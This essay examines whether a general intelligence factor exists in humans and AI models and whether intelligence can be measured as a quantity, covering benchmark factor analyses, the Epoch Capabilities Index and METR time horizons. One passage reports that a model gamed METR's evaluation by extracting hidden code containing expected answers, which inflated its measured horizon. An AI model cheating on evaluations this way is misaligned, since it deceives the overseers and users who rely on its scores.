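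*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites evidence that growth in vocabulary helps people reason about visual patterns, and vice versa, as mutualism predicts. But observing the two abilities grow can't rule out a shared cause, such as a good school, so an experiment that taught only vocabulary would be more convincing.

Kovacs and Conway report that scores on tests of reasoning about visual patterns have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. If people had gained more of one general ability, we would expect vocabulary and arithmetic scores to have risen more. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different parts of the test became weaker, perhaps because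 people have become more specialised. A supporter of g can reply that the gains were in specific abilities and g did not change. That is possible, but it would mean that average IQ can rise without any rise in general intelligence.

The heritability of test scores doesn't show that they reflect one underlying thing. Studies of twins suggest that genetic differences account for between 50 and 80 per cent of the variation in cognitive test scores, though Shalizi prefers an estimate of 34 per cent for IQ. Either figure is compatible with Thomson's model, because if each of 1,000 independent elements is partly heritable, their sum will be too. For example, height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so a number made by adding them together would also be heritable, even though it wouldn't measure any one thing.

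The tests with the highest loadings on g also tend to be the most heritable, which favours at least a weak shared cause. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic influences on different processes be slightly correlated, which they admit weakens the idea behind their model.

Knowing what individual genes do would help even more. A gene that acts through g should affect each test in proportion to that test's loading on g. In the mutualism model, a gene that improves one process should affect that process most, and in a young child it might have no visible effect on anything else. But no single gene has a strong influence on IQ, so researchers would need enormous numbers of people to compare a gene's effects on different tests.

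*Beyond Structure and Change*, a recent study of development, raises problems for all sides. It found that g describes well how children's abilities compare at a given time, but not how each child's abilities change. A ten-year-old who reasons better than her classmates probably has a better memory too, but her memory needn't improve when her reasoning does. The ways abilities affect one another also varied with age and from child to child, whereas in the simple version of mutualism they are fixed. In some phases of development, progress depended more on children's ability to combine several relations at once than on attention and executive control, although process overlap theory might lead us to expect those two to matter most throughout. If these results hold up, a teacher could use g to see which of her pupils is ahead, but not to predict what any of them will get better at next.

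## Do AI systems have a general factor?

Several researchers have looked for a general factor in AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They found that models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. As with people, this pattern could have more than one explanation.

### The first studies

The studies of 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because the models they tested were much weaker than current ones. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. The paper described the scores with three factors, which it called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". But the factors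 were positively correlated, so a general factor could also have described the same scores, as with the verbal and spatial tests in the last section. With only 29 models, the three-factor description also fitted rather poorly.

One of their results bears on Gwern's argument that a network has to learn to reason in order to keep improving its predictions. The language modelling factor, which mostly measured how well a model predicted ordinary text, had a correlation of only 0.22 with reasoning, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. The correlation is probably weak because of the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be worse at predicting text and better at reasoning. This doesn't refute Gwern's argument, which is about the earlier stage of training, but it suggests that prediction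 error is a poor guide to what a finished product can do.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in a much larger sample. For the version they published in 2024, they took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, similar to those psychologists identify in people, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

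Ilić and Gignac suggest that the correlations were higher than in people partly because models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores contain less random error. But the tests were also very alike. Nine of the 12 used questions from a single collection, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that the range of tests was narrow. They called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only what the models had learned.

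Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues used a summary of this kind to make forecasts. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they collected the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance. They used the first three components to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks, which worked better than using computation or model size. We would hope for this kind of success if general ability were a natural kind, since the summary helped predict results that hadn't gone into it. But their best predictions used three numbers for each model rather than one.

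### What model size explains

Kearns suspects that the general factor in these studies largely reflects the number of parameters in each model, and tested this by analysing 4,395 publicly available models on 19 kinds of problem, such as detecting sarcasm and working out whether a logical formula is true. The average correlation was 0.64, and one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tests shared. After Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from each score, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained. Models of the same size can have trained on very different amounts of text, so the total computation used in training might explain more than parameter count does.

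If the factor turned out to be mostly model size, that would be a problem for Kearns, who wants to measure abilities rather than something developers can look up. It would matter less to someone asking whether the abilities have a common cause, because size or computation would be one. It would also fit a commenter's suggestion on Scott Alexander's essay that computation is the only general factor AI systems have.

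Kearns also found that the number of factors depends on how the scores are scaled. Raising a score from 50 to 55 per cent may take much less improvement than raising it from 94 to 99. When Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for this, and for lucky guesses, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. Adding model size hardly changed these figures, so the rescaling removed the dominant factor, although the thesis puts more emphasis on size.

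A single factor does appear in the most recent of these large samples. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Their paper is from March 2026, too early to include GPT-6 Astra, and the leaderboard that Kearns used had stopped accepting models a year earlier.

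### Did the general factor rise and fall?

Krakauer argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has already begun to weaken. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, because nobody ran the oldest models on the newest tests and companies stopped reporting the older tests for new models. His main results therefore come from smaller sets. For 19 models he had complete scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in these scores.

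Part of the general factor comes from progress over time. If we tested children aged four to sixteen, those with bigger feet would know more words, because older children have both. Newer models are likewise better at almost everything, and release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in scores on each of the five benchmarks. Krakauer removed this effect by subtracting the score that steady improvement would predict for each model's release date. The first component then accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variance, and all the correlations were still positive. So the general factor isn't only a result of comparing old models with new ones.

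He then divided the models by period. To include a few more of them, he left out the science benchmark:

| Period | Number of models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 and early 2024 companies all trained bigger networks on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Companies then began to specialise. Some trained models particularly for programming, and others, such as OpenAI with o1, had their models use more computation to reason before answering.

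The 64 per cent is the most striking figure in the table and the least reliable. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. With so few, two unrelated benchmarks will typically correlate at about 0.58, positive or negative, by chance. For four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would then explain between 50 and 67 per cent of the variance on average. So we might well see 64 per cent if the general factor had vanished, but we could also see it if the factor had weakened only a little.

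A comparison of two slightly larger groups is more convincing. On all five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models from the second period and 77 per cent among seven from the third. Krakauer showed that each group has a general factor, but not that the factor is weaker in the third period, and one unusual model can make a big difference in a group of seven. He notes that he also got 77 per cent for all 19 models after removing the effect of release date, and he takes that figure as the current state of the field. But those 19 include the seven from the second period, when he thinks the factor was much stronger.

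Correlations between benchmarks could also fall because the benchmarks have become too easy. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, which accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in each, while luck and the quirks of particular questions account for the rest. The correlation between the tests will be 0.9. If the next group of models differ only a third as much in ability, and the other sources of variance stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.5, although both tests still measure the same thing. Something like this may have happened here, since the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the second period and the third. Krakauer himself warns that a benchmark stops being informative when the best models approach full marks.

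In another analysis, he added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component of the four benchmarks at each step. It always accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variance, peaking at 95.5 per cent in early 2024 and ending at 93.3. Krakauer replies that the older and weaker models stay in this sample and hide what is happening among the newer ones. This can happen, because a group that includes both very weak and very strong models will show high correlations even if the strongest are beginning to specialise. The cumulative figures therefore don't rule out a fall in the first component's share, but they give little support to a sudden one. There has probably been a strong general factor throughout, and nobody has yet shown that it weakened.

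### Apparent trade-offs

Krakauer also looked for specialisation beyond the general factor. He subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, and the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. For example, models that were better at graduate-level science than their overall level would suggest tended to be worse than expected at school arithmetic. He concluded that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another.

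But the calculation would produce negative correlations even if no ability came at the expense of another. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting that component is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. A model that is above its average on some tests has to be below it on others. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25.

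The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.59, which suggests there may be a narrower ability for hard reasoning. But when Krakauer subtracted the effect of release date and left the general factor in place, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Among models of the same age, those that were better at science were usually better at arithmetic too.

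A fall in the general factor, even if real, wouldn't show that AI is moving away from general intelligence, as Krakauer suggests it is. A general factor summarises differences between test-takers, so it can be strong even when all the models are weak. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no differences to summarise and so no general factor, although every model would be competent at everything tested.

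### How models differ from a population of people

AI developers more or less design each new model to beat earlier models on the same benchmarks. People aren't designed to beat earlier people on tests, so correlations between AI benchmarks are harder to interpret than correlations between human test scores.

Models are not independent of one another, because developers keep what worked in earlier ones. Many of the models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few others, and the 4,576 entries on the leaderboard that Kearns used had only 64 different architectures. If one model happens to be good at both history and arithmetic, a hundred modified copies will probably be good at both too, and a correlation calculated from them will include one coincidence a hundred times. This may not have made much difference in Ilić and Gignac's study, since they got very similar results from larger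 samples with more near-copies. But removing near-copies doesn't help if nearly all developers use the same basic design.

Developers also train their models on much the same text from the internet. That text includes a lot of history and programming, so a model that learns more from it will tend to improve at both. Two abilities that have nothing else in common could therefore be correlated because of what people put online.

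Companies also know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. A rich company can prepare its model for all of them. The model's scores will then rise together even if the skills being tested are unrelated, and those scores may be poor predictors of how it performs on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Most pairs are strongly correlated, but in a small sample Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI puzzles, which are meant to test intelligence, with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The models that did better on one didn't necessarily do better on the other. Voters may reward a friendly tone, so this isn't very surprising, but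 it shows that including benchmarks other than exam questions could produce a weaker general factor. Dhar and colleagues would rather measure how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming that any underlying trait explains its performance.

People's scores have these problems too, since children share schools and textbooks, and teachers prepare them for tests. But researchers can run experiments on models that they could never run on children. They could train two otherwise identical networks, one with extra text about programming, and see whether that one is also better at history. If it were, the correlation would be hard to explain by copying, by what is online or by preparation for particular tests.

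### Uneven abilities

Users often notice that AI systems are jagged, meaning that they outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. It may seem odd that such systems have a stronger general factor than people do.

In one test by Haznitrama and colleagues, the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Once she finds it, a new token appears in a box that hasn't yet contained one, and she loses marks for opening boxes that she should know are empty. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as pictures. Its score rose to 0.989 when the researchers added a written description containing only information already in the pictures. People who, like the models, had a record of their earlier moves scored about 0.98 whether they saw text or pictures.

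Another of their tests used Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. People got 81 per cent of the picture puzzles right, but only about 43 per cent of a version made of letters and symbols. The models did better with symbols than with pictures. Psychologists treat these puzzles as a standard measure of reasoning about new problems, but across the ten models in the study, scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with average scores on 11 common benchmarks. Ten models are too few to be sure of that figure. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may also have closed some of these gaps.

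Models' scores on different tests can correlate strongly even when each model is jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others. The correlation depends on how the models compare with one another on each test, not on how well any one model does across tests. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on written problems and 20, 35 and 50 on the same problems in pictures. The correlation is 1 because the models rank in the same order with the same gaps between them, even though every model scores 40 points lower with pictures.

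Factor analysis can't detect a gap like this, because it first rescales the scores on each test to an average of 0. It misses the same kind of gap in people. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face and hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but correlations between test scores don't show this. The general factor is weaker only when models differ in which tests they do relatively well on.

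Models with similar general ability can differ considerably on individual tests. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 20 percentage points, and the general factor left about a third of the variance unexplained. A model's score on a single test would therefore typically be about 12 points above or below what its general ability predicts. Someone choosing between two models with similar overall scores would still need to try both on the intended task.

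A general factor is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. It suggests that a model that does better than other models on today's benchmarks will probably do better on similar ones, but every model might still be very bad at something the benchmarks don't test.

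## Is intelligence a quantity?

A general factor gives each person or model a number. Numbers can put things in order without showing how far apart they are, so these numbers may not be amounts in the way heights are. Mineralogists, for example, use the Mohs scale to rank minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. Topaz is at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, points out that corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond about four times as hard as corundum.

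If intelligence scores are like Mohs numbers, which only rank minerals by hardness, we can say that one model is more intelligent than another, but not that AI is improving faster than it used to or that it is halfway to human level.

### Ranking and measuring

The Mohs scale is ordinal, which means it gives only an order. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number also stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so warming a room from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as warming it from 20°C to 30°C. But the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one, whether measured in metres or inches.

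The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced these terms in 1946. According to *Four Bad Habits of Modern Psychologists*, he was responding to members of a British scientific committee, who said psychologists had no proper units for sensations such as loudness. Stevens also defined measurement as assigning numbers according to rules, a definition that almost any test meets.

As counts of correct answers, exam marks are on a ratio scale, since six is 50 per cent more than four. But nobody would conclude that a pupil with six marks is 50 per cent better at maths than one with four, as Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Traditional IQ testers keep only the ranking of people's marks and fit it to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are therefore equal because the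 testers chose that scale, not because anyone found that the two differences in intelligence were equal.

### What the tests test

In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann warned readers of The New Republic that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales because its results are numbers.

A year later, the same magazine published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), in which the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition to use until further research allowed a wider one, though people often quote it as if he had meant to end the discussion. He also wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence." Some competent army surgeons had done badly on the tests, and he thought this was no reason to doubt their value to the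 army.

Boring compared intelligence to power in physics, and special abilities to machines that use the power. He thought the tests could measure intelligence "roughly although not very finely". But engineers know that power is a quantity partly because they can add it up. Two identical engines pulling the same train deliver twice the power of one. Nobody has found a way to combine two people with an IQ of 100 and get a known amount of intelligence.

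The psychologist Joel Michell made this into a general criticism of his field. He argued in 1997 that length and mass are quantities while sex and nationality are not, and that we need evidence to know which group an attribute belongs to. Amounts of a quantity can be put in order, and they add up to other amounts. *Educational assessment without numbers* explains that measuring something, in the older sense that physicists use, means finding the ratio between an amount of it and a unit. Michell complained that psychologists designed instruments to produce numbers without first testing whether mental abilities have the structure of a quantity. *What are we really measuring?* says that psychologists have "largely ignored rather than refuted" him.

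Abilities might instead have an order without being quantities. A child learns to count, then to add, then to do algebra. Each stage is more advanced than the one before, but in learning algebra she may not gain more of the same thing she gained by learning to add. In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Michell points out that if abilities are like this, teaching that helps at one level won't necessarily help at another. Likewise, a method that took AI models from a preschooler's level to a high-school student's might do little to take them further.

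### A test of whether abilities add up

We can't lay abilities end to end like planks, but psychologists can test for a quantity in a less direct way. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey described conjoint measurement, which applies when two things jointly affect a result, as a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty do. Suppose three pupils try many questions of three kinds and get these proportions right:

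| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| Ben | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| Cara | 85% | 70% | 50% |

Ben does better on hard questions than Ann does on medium ones (40 per cent against 35), so his advantage over Ann outweighs the step from medium to hard. Cara does better on medium questions than Ben does on easy ones (70 per cent against 65), so her advantage over Ben outweighs the step from easy to medium. If these advantages and steps are amounts that add up, Cara's advantage over Ann must outweigh both steps together. Cara should then do better on hard questions than Ann does on easy ones, but she gets 50 per cent and Ann gets 60.

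So no set of numbers for ability and difficulty, added together, could produce this table. The pupils' ability fails the test for a quantity even though their ranking is the same on every kind of question, with Cara ahead of Ben and Ben ahead of Ann. The test uses only the order of the percentages, so it doesn't assume that the percentages themselves measure anything.

With real pupils, a failure like this might be due to chance, so researchers would need a lot of data and several checks of the same sort. If the results passed, that would be evidence that whatever the questions test is a quantity, but it wouldn't show that this quantity is intelligence.

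### The psychometricians' reply

Many psychometricians, the psychologists who design and study mental tests, can say that they don't need a quantity in Michell's sense. *Statistics is not measurement* explains that they design tests to tell people apart consistently and in ways that matter, such as who will do well on a course. A university with 100 places needs to know which applicants are stronger, not by how much. Averages and correlations also tend to change little if we stretch one part of the scale slightly. This is a good defence of most uses of IQ, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how fast intelligence is growing.

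Others compare mental tests to thermometers, as *Causal Rasch models* does for reading tests. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers made from them give slightly different readings, and early scientists had no independent way to tell which was right. They used imperfect thermometers to develop a theory of heat, then used the theory to make better thermometers. Psychologists could reasonably ask for time to do the same. But thermometer makers had fixed points that anyone could reproduce, such as the freezing and boiling of water. Intelligence has no such fixed points, although reading tests may come closer if researchers can predict how hard a passage will be before anyone reads it.

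Salzberger (2013), in *Attempting Measurement of Psychological Attributes*, accepts most of Michell's criticism and recommends treating "this ability is a quantity" as a hypothesis to test against the data. Psychometricians often test it with the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory.

### Equal steps and growing steps

Item response theory estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty from who answered what correctly. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

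P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and e is about 2.72. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If ability is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, it is 88 per cent.

The steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% count as equal because each multiplies the odds of success by 2.72. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 2.72 to 1 at 73% and 7.39 to 1 at 88%. According to the model, an extra point of ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every question, however hard. Real answers can prove this wrong. The three pupils' results, for example, don't fit the model. But psychometricians often drop questions that don't fit, and a good fit then partly reflects which questions they kept.

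Even a perfect fit doesn't settle how big the steps are. Let A be e^θ and D be e^b. The same formula is then

P = A / (A + D)

For a question with b = 0, and therefore D = 1, the two versions compare as follows:

| Ability θ | Ability A | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |

The two versions make identical predictions about every person and every question, so no test result could support one over the other. But ability goes up by 1 each time in the first version, and by 1.72 and then 4.67 in the second. Chess ratings usually follow the first pattern, in which a fixed lead in points gives a fixed chance of winning. Playing strength can be described just as naturally with the second, in which a player who is twice as strong has twice the odds against any opponent.

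Suppose the three people are instead the best AI models of three successive years. One forecaster could say that intelligence is growing linearly and another that it is growing exponentially, without disagreeing about anything a model can do. A third could use the logarithm of θ + 1 as the measure, which gives 0, 0.69 and 1.10, and say that progress is slowing down. Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of its resources also depends on the choice of scale. If we take the exponential of that measure, the same models' intelligence rises as a power of their resources.

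The choice between θ and A can lead to very different forecasts. If last year's best model had a θ of 1, this year's has 2 and human experts have 5, models will match the experts in three years if θ keeps rising by the same amount each year. The corresponding values of A are 2.7, 7.4 and 148, so if A keeps rising by the same amount each year instead, it will take about 30 years.

A longer record would reduce this problem. If θ has risen by 1 every year for a decade, then A has been multiplied by 2.72 every year, and extending either pattern gives the same date. So a forecaster can use a well-established trend without knowing which scale is right. A sudden change of pace is also hard to explain away by choosing another scale. If θ rises by 1 a year and then abruptly starts rising by 2, the graphs of θ and A will both have a corner on the same date.

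### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies item response theory to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of "general capability". Few models have been tested on all the benchmarks, so Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one.

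The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has one more ingredient than the Rasch model:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, shows how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores, then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. In the first version of the index, GPT-5 scored 2.7. One ECI point is now a twentieth of the gap between the two models. The scale has no true zero, so the scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

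The effect of an extra ECI point depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Its odds of success roughly double on WeirdML and increase about eightfold on ARC-AGI. In the Rasch model, an extra point multiplies the odds by the same number on every question, which is what gives the model's equal steps their meaning. The index lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes.

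The size of the steps also depends on the shape of the curve. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts as the same size as one from 73 to 88. On a straight line, the second rise would be about two-thirds the size of the first. Epoch AI tried a line that was straight except at the ends, and it fitted the benchmark scores about as well as the S-shape. Lewis grants that this choice mostly affects small gaps between models and does not change the broad picture.

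Lewis is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the leading models, and since 2024 many have tested mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which recent models are trained to do well. The ECI of the best models began to rise faster in 2024. Progress might really have sped up, but Lewis found that newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the scale itself may have changed at about the same time. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the index is supposed to allow for different slopes.

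Epoch AI launched the index hoping to reveal changes in the pace of progress. It describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number" and provides a chart for converting the value back into expected benchmark scores. The index predicts those scores better than it predicts anything else, so someone comparing two models would do well to look at them first.

### Hours of human work

The time horizon, a measure from the non-profit research group METR (2026), is attractive because time has a true zero and two hours is twice one hour. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* is sceptical of most benchmark scores but counts time horizons among the more natural units because they estimate something in the real world.

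The calculation is item response theory again. If h is the model's horizon and t is the time that a person needs for the task, then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of the human time that of difficulty. The horizon itself is therefore like A in the rewritten Rasch model, and the ECI is like θ. This is why the ECI can look like a fairly straight line on a graph while time horizons shoot upwards. Someone who asks which graph shows the true speed of progress is mostly comparing two ways of drawing the same thing.

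Lewis shows that if we treat hours as amounts of capability, a single update would be a bigger advance than everything before it in the history of computing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is more than Opus 4.5's whole horizon. If we count doublings instead, the update was worth about 1.3, compared with about 14 to get from one second to 293 minutes. That seems much more sensible, but we judge it so from our prior sense of progress rather than from the data.

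The unit also depends on which people are timed. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired on tasks from maintaining METR's software, so a task that takes the hired people ten hours may take the engineers one. Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the exponential growth of time horizons may be due as much to people as to AI.

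The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model could do a nurse's or a lawyer's work for a day. The set also combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and METR's graph begins to climb faster at about the point where models move from one group to the other. Both this graph and the ECI show an acceleration in 2024, but they may not be independent evidence of it. Lewis thinks both measures could have the same fault, because the harder tasks in each may separate models more sharply than the easier ones.

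METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's time horizon can depend on scoring. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave a horizon of 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

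METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. From other evidence, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. But the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and measuring time more precisely wouldn't narrow the gap. Finding a hidden answer takes skill, which someone worried about hacking might want to count but someone hiring a programmer would not. Hours are a good unit, but we still have to decide which skills to count.

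### Intelligence per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that refers neither to people nor to a list of benchmarks. He defines a system's "intelligence density" as

I = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. C is the length, in bits, of the program and data needed to specify the system. For a neural network, that is the total size of its parameters. A system scores higher when it can do many different things with few instructions.

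For example, a multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits in all. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, so the table's density is about 6.6/700, or 0.01. Bigger tables have even lower densities. The method children learn at school uses the same table plus rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. Its density for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.83 for 100 digits and keeps growing with n. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit in this way, and that otherwise it may only be memorising.

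This is a useful way to describe the difference between learning a rule and storing answers, a difference that Gwern's argument about large networks also relies on. But it is a poor measure of general intelligence. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25. Choi estimates that a human brain needs about 10^14 bits, so if we counted only its ability to multiply 100-digit numbers, its density would be less than a hundred-billionth of the school method's. Choi replies that low density in any one subject is "the cost of breadth, not a defect", and that what matters is whether the density keeps growing. But a procedure for addition, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain all pass that test, and since the result is only a yes or a no, we can't use it to rank the four by intelligence.

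A high density also does not require correct answers. Choi accepts that a source of truly random numbers technically passes, because its outputs are unlimited and unpredictable. He rules it out by asking whether the outputs are correct, but somebody has to say what counts as correct in each subject.

Choi claims that even if intelligence isn't a natural kind, his formula measures "a real physical quantity". But he also says the result depends on the subject and on the level at which we describe the system. Storing a network's parameters in 16 bits each instead of 32 doubles its density, even if its answers stay the same. He compares this to how physicists describe matter in terms of quarks, atoms or bonds depending on the scale. But the temperature of a gas doesn't double when a physicist records its properties with fewer digits. Once we fix all these choices, the formula has a true zero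 and meaningful ratios, but it is much harder to show that a ratio scale measures intelligence than to invent one.

### What the essay establishes

Notes from the Circus argues, without defining intelligence, that nobody has justified the assumption that it is a quantity. That is a fair summary of Michell's criticism. It is a problem for anyone who talks about "linearly increasing intelligence", as Altman does, because the phrase has no definite meaning until somebody says which increases in intelligence are equal and why.

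The essay's argument doesn't fully support its title. An untested assumption may still be true, and people compared temperatures long before they had a good theory of heat. Researchers can also run the tests more easily on AI than on people, because they can give the same model thousands of questions without tiring it and reset it so that it doesn't remember earlier ones. If models passed the conjoint test on a wide range of tasks, and one scale also made the effects of computation and training data simple to state, we would have a reason to prefer that scale, much as physicists have reasons to prefer one temperature scale.

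Some of the most important claims about AI don't require intelligence to be a quantity. If a model did better than every person at every kind of mental task, it would have overtaken us on any scale that ranks better performance higher. Similarly, a jeweller can see that a diamond scratches every other stone in the shop without knowing how many times harder it is. But the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen at a certain speed does require a quantity, and David Chalmers admits that his version of the argument works on some measures and fails on others.

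## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

Anyone who measures intelligence has to decide which tasks count. People usually pick tasks that humans do, so a high score may show only that a system resembles us. A definition of general intelligence that didn't mention humans would let us ask whether a person, a bat or a computer program has it without assuming that people do.

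### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

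According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argues that in theory, with enough time, memory and data, a general system can learn anything computable, meaning anything a computer program could do. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models are approximately systems of this kind.

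LeCun and three co-authors made a fuller case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, use her hands and reason about abstract things. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They think both reasons are circular, because both involve defining generality by what humans do and then finding that humans have it.

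Goldfeder and colleagues add that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, and that this hides how specialised we are. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but engineers found it much easier to build a machine that plays chess than one that walks. Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are no longer difficult to write, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun says this is because people can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves. Hassabis finds it more impressive that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

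### Are humans general?

The chess argument shows that human performance is a poor absolute standard, but not that humans lack generality. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist but is still the more general doctor. Carlsen could be bad at chess by a computer's standards and still be able to learn law or carpentry.

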